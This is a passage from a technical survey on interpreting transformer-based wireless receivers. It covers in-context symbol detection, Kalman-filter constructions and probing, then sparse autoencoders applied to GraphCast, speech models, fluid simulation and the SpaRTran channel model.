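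A received pilot is Hxᵢ plus noise z, where H describes the channel to all the antennas. Its weight is therefore exp(yᵀWHxᵢ) times a noise factor, exp(yᵀWz). As the number of pilots grows, the average noise factor approaches the same value for every symbol and cancels. If W is the inverse of the noise covariance matrix (1/σ² for independent noise of equal strength), the result converges to the true posterior as the number of pilots goes to infinity.

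Kunde and colleagues also proved that, with infinitely many infinitely long prompts, the training loss is a convex function of W and the inverse noise covariance minimises it. Gradient descent on this limiting loss therefore cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. However, they fixed most of the layer in advance, making the attention scores depend only on received samples and using the pilot symbols as the values, so only W is learned.

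The proof assumes that the channel stays constant for all the pilots and the new sample, that the symbols have equal energy, and that the noise is Gaussian. It also assumes the same noise covariance in every prompt, because W contains the noise level as a fixed weight. If the SNR changes, this layer keeps using the old value, however many pilots it receives.

Kunde and colleagues trained such a layer on prompts of 700 pilots with four antennas. Its cross-entropy approached that of the true posterior as they added test pilots. They did not report whether the trained W matched the inverse covariance.

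They attribute the slow convergence to the noise factor, which occasionally takes very large values. In the example with y = 0.5 and σ² = 0.5, about 65 pilots per symbol reduce the error in the factor's average to 10%. With y = 1 and σ² = 0.1, the same accuracy requires about 2.2 million pilots per symbol, although a sample that strong leaves little doubt about the bit.

### A symbol that no pilot carried

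The single layer has a more basic limitation when there are few pilots, because it can only assign probability to symbols that appear in the prompt. With four random QPSK pilots, 91% of prompts lack at least one of the four symbols. If the transmitter sends a missing symbol, the layer assigns it zero probability and the cross-entropy is infinite.

Kunde and colleagues also trained a 12-layer transformer with the architecture of GPT-2, an early language model, which does not have this problem. On time-varying channels, with speeds of 5, 15 and 30 metres per second, it matched the exact Bayesian posterior at every context length. It must therefore do something that the layer in the theorem cannot, perhaps using pilots that carried +1 to work out how −1 would arrive.

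The 12-layer model also clearly outperformed methods that estimate the channel once and treat the estimate as exact, even though much uncertainty about the channel remains after only a few pilots.

In another experiment, the channel was randomly either a single line-of-sight path or a random mixture of many paths (Rayleigh fading), and the transformer was not given the channel type. On line-of-sight channels, it performed nearly as well as a receiver that was given the type, and it beat a conventional LMMSE-based receiver even without pilots. Kunde and colleagues infer that it identifies the channel type from the received samples.

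Their line-of-sight formula may explain why pilots were unnecessary, because it sets the channel at one of the four antennas to exactly 1, whatever the angle of arrival. A network that recognises this channel type can therefore read the symbol directly from that antenna. Giving all four antennas the same random phase would remove this regularity and show how much the result depends on it.

### Remembered channels and new ones

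A transformer that performs well on new channels may have learned a general method, or it may match each new channel to one it saw in training. Zecchin, Yu and Simeone (2023), in *In-Context Learning for MIMO Equalization Using Transformer-Based Sequence Models*, found signs of each, depending on the number of training channels.

The transformer has two layers with four attention heads each. It receives 20 pilot pairs from a link that has two antennas at each end and uses QPSK symbols, with received samples rounded to four bits per component. The number of training channels was varied from 1 to 32,768 at an SNR of 10 dB, and the network was compared with two Bayesian equalisers. One has a prior restricted to the training channels, and the other uses the true channel distribution.

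When trained on fewer than 32 channels, the transformer had about the same squared error as the equaliser restricted to those channels. When trained on more than 64, its error matched the error of the equaliser given the true distribution. A channel in this link consists of eight real numbers, so 32 examples cover the possibilities sparsely, and the restricted equaliser does badly on most new channels.

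The restricted equaliser also has a form that attention could implement. It averages the symbol estimates from the stored channels, weighting each by how well its channel fits the pilots. Without the rounding, these weights are a softmax of negative squared errors. Two equalisers can have the same average error and still disagree on individual samples, so a stricter comparison would calculate both Bayesian estimates for every prompt and measure which is closer to the transformer's output. For a network trained on 16 channels, one could then look for activations that identify the best-matching channel and patch them in from another prompt.

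Zecchin and colleagues also tested how the transformer responds to the noise level. Networks trained only at 0 dB or only at 30 dB did considerably worse at other SNRs, as would be expected if the weights encoded the noise level. A network trained on the whole range performed almost as well as the optimal equaliser that is given the channel and noise level. It outperformed an LMMSE equaliser given the same information, because the LMMSE formula does not account for the rounding and treats the symbols as Gaussian.

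The network trained on the whole range must obtain the noise level from its input, as DeepRx does. The 20 pilots provide 80 real measurements, and fitting the eight channel values to them leaves 72 degrees of freedom. Ignoring the rounding, this is enough to estimate the noise variance to within about 17%, or 0.7 dB. A probe that accurately predicts SNR from this transformer would therefore need the same raw-input control as a probe on DeepRx.

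### A Kalman filter built by hand

The channel of a moving phone drifts between pilots, so a receiver should combine its previous estimate with each new measurement. The Kalman filter is the standard method for this. It assumes that the hidden state evolves as xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ plus noise, and that each measurement is yₜ = Cxₜ plus noise. Its estimate of the next state is

x̂ₜ = Ax̂ₜ₋₁ + L(yₜ₋₁ − Cx̂ₜ₋₁)

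The gain L determines how much the filter adjusts its estimate when a measurement differs from the expected value. For example, with A = 0.9, C = 1 and L = 0.4, a previous estimate of 1 and a measurement of 1.5 give a new estimate of 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.1. With the right gain, no other linear filter has a smaller mean squared error.

In *Can a Transformer Represent a Kalman Filter?*, Goel and Bartlett (2023) constructed an attention layer that approximates the Kalman filter. The layer receives its last H estimates with the corresponding measurements and computes one Kalman step from each pair. It then averages the results, with weights that fall off as exp(−βd²), where d is the distance from the newest result. When β is large, nearly all the weight goes to the newest result, which is the one the Kalman filter would use.

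They prove that the layer's error stays below any chosen limit at all times if β is large enough. The proof is needed because a small error in one estimate enters the next and could grow. In the example, with H = 10 and a permitted error of 0.1, their bound requires β to be about 7,400.

The construction is weak evidence of how a trained transformer would track a channel. With H = 1, the softmax has only one result to weight and the layer is exactly the Kalman filter, so attention contributes nothing to the estimate. The proof mainly shows that the softmax need not make the estimate worse. A, C and L are also built into the weights, so the layer works for one known system and does not learn a new one from examples. Goel and Bartlett did not study what a transformer learns in training, which they leave to future work.

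*Transformers as Implicit State Estimators* (2024) writes out the full Kalman update as a sequence of transformer operations, such as multiplication and division, with reserved space for the state and its uncertainty. It describes this as a proof that the architecture can represent the update, with no guarantee that training will produce it. *In-Context Learning of Linear Dynamical Systems with Transformers* (2025) likewise studies which systems a simplified transformer can handle, but does not establish which algorithm a trained one encodes.

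### Do trained weights match the theory?

*In-context denoising with one-layer transformers* (Smart, Bietti and Sengupta, 2025) compares trained weights with a formula. The task resembles symbol estimation, but the examples in the context are free of noise. In one version, the examples are 500 random points from an unknown 8-dimensional subspace of a 16-dimensional space. The network then receives a noisy version of another point from the subspace and has to recover the original.

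The optimal method projects the noisy point onto the subspace and shrinks the result. A single layer with linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, can do this if its two weight matrices are multiples of the identity. The product of the two scaling factors must be 1/(σ₀² + σ²), where σ₀² is the variance of the points and σ² is that of the noise. With σ₀² = 2 and σ² = 1, the product is 1/3.

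The trained matrices were nearly diagonal, with a product of 0.327. Other random starting points gave similar weights, except that both matrices sometimes had the opposite sign, which leaves the product unchanged. A softmax layer trained on the same task had multiples of 0.194 and 1.607, whose product is 0.312. Smart and colleagues explain that softmax is almost linear when its scores are small, so it can implement the same solution.

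This result is direct evidence that training can find the predicted weights, comparable to the measurements of LISTA's matrices. But it comes from a single layer whose architecture was chosen to fit the solution, and a 12-layer receiver has far more ways to solve its task.

*Two-Layer Linear Auto-Regressive Models Estimate Latent States* (2026) proves a result about training a linear network, a simpler model than a transformer, to predict one long series of measurements. Under certain conditions, the trained network's hidden values approximate the Kalman filter's state estimates, up to an invertible linear transformation. A linear probe could undo that transformation, so the theory predicts that a probe would recover the estimates. However, the network learns only one system, and the paper leaves learning new systems from context as an open problem.

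### Two circuits for one series

The most detailed study of a trained transformer on linear systems is by Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*. They trained a 12-layer transformer with 2.42 million parameters to predict series of five-dimensional vectors. Each series follows

xᵢ₊₁ = Uxᵢ

where U is a random orthogonal matrix, meaning a rotation that may include a reflection. There is no noise, so six consecutive values are enough to calculate U and predict the rest of the series exactly.

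The task is difficult because each training sequence switches between up to 25 series. A label marks the start of each segment, and a series that returns continues from where it stopped. The researchers reassign the labels in each sequence, so the model has to learn from context which label belongs to which series. To test recall, they give the model ten values from each of up to 19 series, then repeat one of the labels and have the model predict how that series continues.

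The first value after the label is predictable only from the label, because nothing else indicates which series has returned. To predict the second value, the model could ignore the label and identify the series from the first value. Daniels and colleagues tested whether it uses the label for both predictions.

The model apparently uses different mechanisms to predict the first and second values. It learned to predict the second value early in training and the first much later. Tests with out-of-distribution labels indicated that predictions from the second value onwards largely do not depend on the label. The researchers then used edge pruning, which removes as many connections between a model's components as possible while preserving a chosen prediction. The connections needed for the first value did not overlap with those needed for the second.

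This is much stronger evidence for two separate mechanisms than error curves alone could provide. The complete lack of overlap is still surprising, because both predictions require knowledge of U, and one might expect the model to calculate it only once. The model may contain several copies of this calculation, in which case pruning could keep a different copy for each prediction. One could test this by removing the connections found for one prediction from the full model and measuring how accurate the other prediction remains.

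The pruning also shows which connections matter, but not what formula they compute. For example, orthogonal matrices preserve length, so every vector in a series is as long as the first. The model could recognise a returning series by that length before using U. A test in which vectors have the same length across all series would show whether the model relies on this shortcut. The shortcut would be unreliable in a radio receiver, where noise changes the length of every sample.

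### Probes on trained transformers

*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) combines probes with activation patching to identify which algorithm a language model uses on hidden Markov models. In a hidden Markov model, an unobserved state changes at random and produces the observations. The classical solution keeps a probability for each possible state and updates it after every observation, much as the Kalman filter updates its estimate.

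The study converts each observation into an abstract token, records the language model's activations and trains linear probes to predict the quantities that each candidate algorithm would compute. Before training the probes, it reduces the activations to their main directions of variation to keep the probes from relying on directions that the model does not use. It then patches activations at chosen layers and positions to test whether the model uses a quantity that the probes can decode.

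*Transformers Can Implement Preconditioned Richardson Iteration for In-Context Gaussian Kernel Regression* (2026) is a good example of how to control a probe. Its transformer learns to fit a smooth curve to noisy examples. The proposed algorithm, preconditioned Richardson iteration, improves the fit step by step, so each layer could correspond to one iteration, as in LISTA. The predictions of linear probes on successive layers moved steadily towards the classical solution.

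To check whether the probes produced this trend, the study applied them to a transformer with random weights, with and without retraining them. It also replaced the probes with the trained transformer's own output layer. The output layer's predictions moved closer to the probes' predictions with depth and closely matched them in the final layers. The study concludes that the transformer itself refines the predictions. These checks provide stronger evidence than the published DeepRx probes do, but only an intervention could show that later layers use the earlier predictions.

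### Lookup or channel estimate?

No published study appears to have examined the inside of a trained in-context receiver in these ways. One useful experiment would test whether the receiver looks up similar received pilots, as in the theorem by Kunde and colleagues, or estimates the channel from all the pilots and then applies the tanh formula. Prompts with unequal numbers of +1 and −1 pilots can distinguish between these two mechanisms without access to the activations.

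The table gives the predicted outputs for h = 1 and σ² = 0.5, ignoring errors from the limited number of pilots. These values are calculated from the formulas above and are not published results.

| Pilots in the prompt | New sample | Lookup | Channel estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of +1, 20 of −1 | 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 30 of +1, 10 of −1 | 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| 40 of +1 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.76 |

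The lookup treats the share of each symbol among the pilots as its prior probability. This does no harm when the two symbols occur equally often, so an ordinary test set with long prompts would hardly distinguish the lookup from channel estimation. If all 40 pilots are +1, the lookup can output only +1, whereas a receiver that estimates the channel can infer that a negative sample probably came from −1. Such a prompt would be extremely rare in training, so a fairer test would use prompts of two or three pilots, which often contain only one symbol.

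If the outputs suggested that the transformer estimates the channel, a researcher could look for that estimate in the activations. Suppose a probe finds directions that encode h. Patching the activations along those directions from a prompt with h = 0.5 into one with h = 1 should change the output for y = 0.5 from tanh(1) ≈ 0.76 to tanh(0.5) ≈ 0.46. If the output stayed at 0.76, either the network would not be using the estimate found by the probe, or it would hold another copy elsewhere.

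Newer receivers make this search harder. The input to *SWAN-Rx* (2026) already includes channel estimates calculated from the pilots, so finding the channel in its activations with a probe would be weak evidence that the network estimates the channel itself. *SWAN-Rx* also describes a receiver by Fan and colleagues that adds previously detected symbols to its context. An incorrect decision becomes a false example for later symbols, and a researcher would have to trace its effect through several runs of the network. The receiver of Zecchin and colleagues is a better place to start because it has only two layers, its code is public, and the optimal estimate is available for every prompt.

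## Sparse autoencoders on physical signals

A probe can find only quantities that the researcher names in advance, such as the channel or the noise level, but a sparse autoencoder does not need such a list. It is a network trained to reconstruct another network's activations from a few active entries of a large dictionary, and researchers hope that each entry will represent something recognisable. Two arXiv searches found no studies that applied sparse autoencoders to neural receivers or wireless foundation models (large networks pretrained on channel measurements), though such work may exist elsewhere. The closest evidence comes from networks that forecast weather, process speech and simulate fluid flow.

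### More features than dimensions

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret a layer by studying its neurons one at a time. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, under which networks represent more features than they have dimensions by giving the features overlapping directions (summarised in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, 2026).

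The overlap causes little error if few features are active at once. Two random directions in a space of 512 dimensions have a typical inner product of 1/√512, or 0.044. If 32 features of strength 1 are active, they typically change the measured strength of another feature by √32 × 0.044, or 0.25. With 512 active features, the error would be about 1, as large as the feature itself. A layer of 512 numbers can therefore represent thousands of features if only a few dozen are active at once.

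### Learning the dictionary

The most detailed study of a physical system, *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (MacMillan and Ouellette, 2025), examines GraphCast. This DeepMind network has 36.7 million parameters and was trained on 40 years of records to forecast the weather. GraphCast takes two successive states of the atmosphere and predicts the state six hours later. It covers the globe with a mesh of 40,962 nodes, which exchange information in 16 rounds, or layers. After each layer, every node holds 512 numbers.

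MacMillan and Ouellette chose layer 8. Their main dictionary has 4,096 entries, of which at most 32 may be active at a node. If v is the list of 512 numbers at one node, the autoencoder computes

a = TopK(E(v − b))

v̂ = Da + b

The encoder matrix E produces 4,096 scores, and TopK keeps the 32 largest and sets the rest to zero. Each column of the decoder matrix D is the direction for one dictionary entry, scaled to length 1 so that the score gives the entry's strength. The reconstruction v̂ is the sum of the 32 active directions, weighted by their scores, plus a constant offset b. Training adjusts E, D and b to bring v̂ close to v. This resembles sparse recovery with LISTA, except that training must also find the dictionary and the encoder has only one step.

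An entry that never reaches the top 32 receives no gradient from the reconstruction error, so it can stay unused indefinitely. MacMillan and Ouellette call an entry dead if it has not been active for 5 million node activations, about as many as one month of weather data provides. To revive dead entries, they add a second loss term, with a weight of 1/32, that trains the 512 highest-scoring dead entries to predict v − v̂, the part of v that the live entries miss.

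The number of active entries is largely a matter of choice. MacMillan and Ouellette tried limits from 16 to 256, and the reconstruction error fell roughly as a power law, with no obvious stopping point.

### Storms, sea ice and the mesh itself

To interpret an entry, MacMillan and Ouellette mapped where on the globe it is active and how this changes over time. One entry is active over dry land in the early morning, another follows the belt of heavy tropical rain, and a third is active over rain forests in daylight. Averaged over all entries, the activity has clear peaks at periods of a year, half a year, a day, and half a day.

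Several dictionary entries are active in patterns that follow the construction of GraphCast's mesh rather than the weather. The mesh is made by repeatedly dividing the faces of a 20-sided solid, and the nodes from early rounds have more and longer connections. A dictionary for DeepRx might likewise have entries for pilot cells or the edges of the grid.

The researchers also trained a dictionary on a GraphCast with random weights. It had the same daily and yearly peaks, so the peaks reflect the weather data and are not evidence of learning. The 20 strongest entries did look different when compared by eye. Those from the trained network resembled weather patterns, while most of those from the random network marked fixed regions. Automated scores might not have distinguished the two networks, judging by the title of a paper on language models, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish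 Trained and Random Transformers* (2025).

Two entries track the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice through the year, although GraphCast neither takes ice extent as input nor predicts it. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that the network infers ice extent from the weather, but stress that they show only a correlation. An entry that responded to air temperature over the polar oceans would follow a similar yearly curve. A stricter test would subtract the average seasonal cycle from both the entry's activation and the ice extent, then check whether the entry is unusually weak in years with unusually little ice.

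The match with tropical cyclones is more convincing. Using maps of labelled cyclones from 2019 to 2021, the researchers tested how well the strength of each single entry predicts whether a node lies inside a cyclone. They scored the predictions by F1, which is

2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

The best entry, number 3243, scored 0.48, and the best single neuron scored 0.01. Cyclones cover only about one node in 10,000, or four nodes per map. An entry that correctly flagged two of those four nodes and wrongly flagged two others would score 0.5.

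The neuron's score is better than random, although MacMillan and Ouellette call it essentially random. At these proportions, marking half of all nodes at random scores 0.0002. Marking 800 nodes, including all four in the cyclone, would score 0.01 and narrow the search to 2% of the globe. The dictionary entry is still far better, but it combines many neurons, so a linear probe on all 512 numbers would be a fairer comparison than a single neuron.

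The advantage also depends on the phenomenon. For atmospheric rivers, long bands of moist air, a single neuron scored 0.30 and beat one of the dictionaries. No entry in any dictionary scored above 0.1 for blocking, in which a weather system stays in place for days. For cyclones, dictionaries of 2,048 and 4,096 entries did better than larger ones. MacMillan and Ouellette suspect that larger dictionaries split cyclones into several entries, perhaps one per region.

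### Strengthening a hurricane

To test whether the forecast depends on entry 3243, the researchers multiplied its strength by a constant factor and decoded the result. They then added back the remainder v − v̂, so that the dictionary's reconstruction errors would not affect the forecast. They did this at each of the 40 steps of a ten-day forecast for Hurricane Ida that started on 28 August 2021, shortly before the storm reached Category 4.

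Factors above 1 strengthened the winds and lowered the central pressure, and factors below 1 did the opposite, in the expected order. At 1.5, the largest factor, the storm grew without limit. With the other factors, from 0.5 to 1.1, it kept roughly the same path and weakened over land. Other cyclones responded similarly.

MacMillan and Ouellette also checked the altered forecasts against physical laws, including conservation of mass and the balance of forces around the eye of the storm:

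g ∂Z/∂r = v²/r + fv

Here v is the speed of the wind around the eye, r the distance from the eye, Z the height of a surface of constant pressure, g the acceleration due to gravity, and f a constant for the Earth's rotation at that latitude. The left side measures how steeply the pressure changes. For a wind of 50 metres per second at 50 kilometres from the eye, a 10% increase in speed requires a pressure gradient about 20% steeper. With moderate factors, wind and pressure changed together and kept this balance.

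The experiment shows that the output depends on the entry, which the DeepRx probes did not establish. The force balance is harder to interpret. Eight more layers follow the altered one and the forecast runs for many steps, so GraphCast might restore the balance after almost any disturbance, a possibility MacMillan and Ouellette leave open. They also point out that an entry like this might detect only strong rotation. The result does not rule this out, because amplifying a rotation detector would also strengthen a hurricane. Two controls would help: multiplying another entry active in the same storm by the same factor, and checking whether entry 3243 responds to rotating storms outside the tropics.

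### Speech networks

Speech is closer to a radio signal because the input is a noisy waveform. In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries on every encoder layer of Whisper, which transcribes speech, and HuBERT, which learns from audio without transcripts. Each dictionary has 6,144 entries, with an average of 50 active per time frame. Some entries respond to laughter or whispering, and two in HuBERT mark the beginning and end of speech.

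The paper reports that over half of the entries reappear when training starts from a different random seed. For HuBERT, this holds only in the later layers. The share is 7% in layer 1, 29% in layer 4, 48% in layer 7, 70% in layer 10 and 51% in layer 12. An analyst who named the entries of an early layer would have to redo most of the names after retraining the dictionary with a new seed.

Aparin and colleagues labelled entries with phonemes, the basic sounds of speech, and report an accuracy of 92% for Whisper and 89% for HuBERT. They count a frame as correct if any active entry has the right label. Dozens of entries can be active in one frame, and English has only about 40 phonemes, so even shuffled labels might give high accuracy. These figures therefore also need a baseline.

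The best-tested application reduces Whisper's tendency to detect speech in recordings that contain none. Aparin and colleagues found the 100 entries that best predict these false detections and shifted each by a fixed amount in the opposite direction. Averaged over three sets of recordings without speech, false detections fell from 37% to 11%, while the share of words Whisper got wrong in clean speech rose from 5.1% to 5.5%. With shifts three times as large, false detections nearly vanished, but Whisper got 98.4% of words wrong.

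This is useful engineering, but it provides less evidence about individual entries than the hurricane experiment does, because the researchers changed 100 of them at once. A simpler baseline that used a single steering vector, computed without the dictionary, reduced false detections to about 22% with a word error rate of 5.3%. The researchers did not compare the two methods at equal word error rates, so steering more strongly with the baseline vector might have worked as well. The false detection rate is also based on Whisper's own estimate of whether speech is present, not on its transcripts.

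*Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* (Koriagin, Aparin and colleagues, 2026) raised the probability of laughter in synthesized speech from 0.02 to 0.79 while preserving the spoken words. Sparse autoencoders have been harder to apply to audio codecs, which compress sound. Aparin and colleagues left out their results for the codec EnCodec because its activations were not sparse enough. *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead trains dictionaries on individual codec frames to control a speaker's apparent age, gender and accent.

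Simple concepts can also involve many entries. Aparin and colleagues had to remove 1,152 entries, or 19% of the dictionary, to erase the spoken letter A from HuBERT's or Whisper's activations. They attribute this to redundancy and to the distributed nature of speech. The sparsity rule itself can also spread a continuous quantity across many entries.

### One phase angle, many entries

A receiver has to represent the phase θ of the channel, and a natural way is with the two-dimensional vector (cos θ, sin θ). Suppose a sparse autoencoder has m entries whose directions are evenly spaced around the circle, and only one may be active to represent the phase.

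The best it can do is to choose the nearest direction. If this is δ degrees away from the true phase, the best strength is cos δ, and the remaining error has length sin δ. The nearest direction is never more than 180/m degrees away, so the worst squared error, relative to the squared length of the pair, is

sin²(180°/m)

| Entries | Largest phase error | Worst squared error | Average squared error |
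|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 22.5° | 14.6% | 5.0% |
| 16 | 11.3° | 3.8% | 1.3% |
| 32 | 5.6° | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 1.8° | 0.1% | 0.03% |

Training favors a smaller error, so a large dictionary will tend to use many entries to represent the phase. A researcher inspecting them one by one would find an entry for phases near 0 degrees, another for phases near 11 degrees, and so on. All 32 would look like genuine features, but the network represents a single continuous variable. A dictionary could split the SNR-ordered curve in DeepRx's activations in the same way, with separate entries for low, medium and high SNR.

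The reconstruction can also be too coarse for a substitution test. With eight entries, the phase can be wrong by up to 22.5 degrees, which would distort a QPSK symbol's LLRs slightly more than the 20-degree pilot rotation described earlier.

The example offers one reason why entries change between random seeds. Turning all 32 directions by 5 degrees gives a dictionary with exactly the same errors, so both versions have the same loss.

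### More active entries, or whole curves

One remedy is to allow more active entries. With two, the positive and negative directions of the cosine and sine axes are enough to reconstruct the phase exactly. A phase of 30 degrees, for example, has strengths of 0.87 on the cosine axis and 0.5 on the sine axis. But the limit applies to everything the layer represents, so a second entry used for the phase is unavailable for the noise level, the transmitted symbol or other quantities.

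Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied this choice for curves and surfaces in general. A dictionary can *capture* a curve with a small group of entries that together span it, like the four axis directions, or *tile* it with entries that each cover a short stretch, like the 32 directions. In simulations with circles, spheres and other known shapes, capture worked best when about four entries were active. With fewer, the dictionary broke the shapes into pieces. With more, it spread each shape over many redundant entries, so raising the limit on active entries does not by itself solve the problem.

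They then trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model, and found that all five needed many more entries to represent each of its curves than the curve had dimensions. For calendar years, for example, some entries responded to the last digit and others to the decade.

Entries that each cover part of the same curve can sometimes be regrouped. Bhalla and colleagues grouped entries by whether they tend to be active together or to exclude each other, since entries for neighbouring parts of a curve may rarely be active at the same time. This recovered the right groups for three known concepts, while comparing the entries' directions did not. They regard regrouping as a workaround and argue that future methods should fit curves and surfaces directly. Regrouping is easier for a receiver with a simulator, because a researcher could turn the channel's phase slowly through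 a full circle and record which entries become active in turn.

To turn every phase by the same angle, a researcher has to rotate both coordinates together, because scaling a single entry turns different phases by different amounts. In the four-direction dictionary, multiplying the cosine entry by 1.5 moves a phase of 30 degrees to 21 degrees and lengthens the pair by 39%. At 0 degrees, the same factor changes only the length.

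Hu, Glatt and Liu (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders as a Steering Basis for Phase Synchronization*, studied a network that simulates fluid flow past a cylinder, where vortices form at regular intervals behind it. Such a network can predict the right vortices at the wrong times. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 1,024 dictionary entries on the network's 128-dimensional activations and looked for pairs of entries that oscillate at the same frequency, a quarter of a cycle apart. The entries in one pair were about 89 degrees apart, so they behaved almost like a sine and a cosine.

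They then rotated the pairs to shift the flow by eight time steps, about a third of a cycle. This closed 26.1% of the gap in squared error between the original and the shifted flow. The same procedure closed 16.0% with principal components and 4.1% with the raw activations. Holding single entries at a constant value made the error almost six times as large, and multiplying them by constant factors more than doubled it.

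The failure of the constant factors is odd, because Hu and colleagues optimised them, and a factor of 1 would have left the flow unchanged. The optimisation must have gone wrong or pursued a different goal, so the figure overstates the case against scaling. The gain from rotation is probably overstated too, because the study covers only one kind of flow and one size of shift, and the researchers fitted the rotations and chose their settings on the same simulation they used for the final score. Still, the ranking of the three representations suggests that the dictionary separated the oscillation from the rest of the flow better than principal components did.

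### SpaRTran: a dictionary of delays

Radio engineers can avoid part of this difficulty by specifying the dictionary in advance. *Simplicity is Key* (Ott, Mattick and colleagues, 2026) presents SpaRTran, a transformer pretrained on unlabeled channel measurements. It represents each measured channel as the sum of a few radio paths. A receiver of limited bandwidth records a path with a given delay as a pulse of known shape, called a sinc, so each dictionary entry is a sinc pulse at one delay.

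The transformer converts the measurement into an internal representation z. An output stage uses z to select the active dictionary entries and assign each one a magnitude and a phase. The loss rewards accurate reconstruction with few active entries. Because each entry's coefficient is complex, a single entry can represent a path of any phase, so the dictionary does not need separate entries for different phase ranges.

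However, delay is still a continuous variable, so the dictionary needs many entries to cover its range. If neighbouring entries are half a sample apart, a path midway between them loses 19% of its energy when only one entry is active. With a spacing of an eighth of a sample, the loss is 1.3%. The splitting is harmless here because the engineer chose the delays and can see which entries are neighbours.

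Ott and colleagues use the sparse dictionary to improve training, and say that interpretable features are not their goal. They then fine-tune the network to locate a transmitter or choose a beam. In one indoor data set, with half of the labels, their average position error was 0.30 metres, compared with 0.42 metres for the strongest competing method. With 5% of the labels or fewer, the competing method did better. Without the mechanism that enforces sparsity, pretraining was worse than no pretraining.

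SpaRTran can also learn its dictionary from data, as an ordinary sparse autoencoder does. This raised the 90th-percentile position error by only 3 millimetres. The dictionary therefore doesn't need physical meaning for the model to be accurate, and a learned dictionary that works well need not consist of sinc pulses. Comparing each learned entry with the pulses from the formula would be an easy way to check whether it does.

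Even the fixed dictionary explains only the output of the pretraining stage. The position-estimating part of the network receives z, which is not sparse, and never uses the list of paths. To test whether its estimate depends on a particular echo, a researcher could simulate the same channel with and without that echo, patch the resulting difference into z, and measure how far the estimated position moves.
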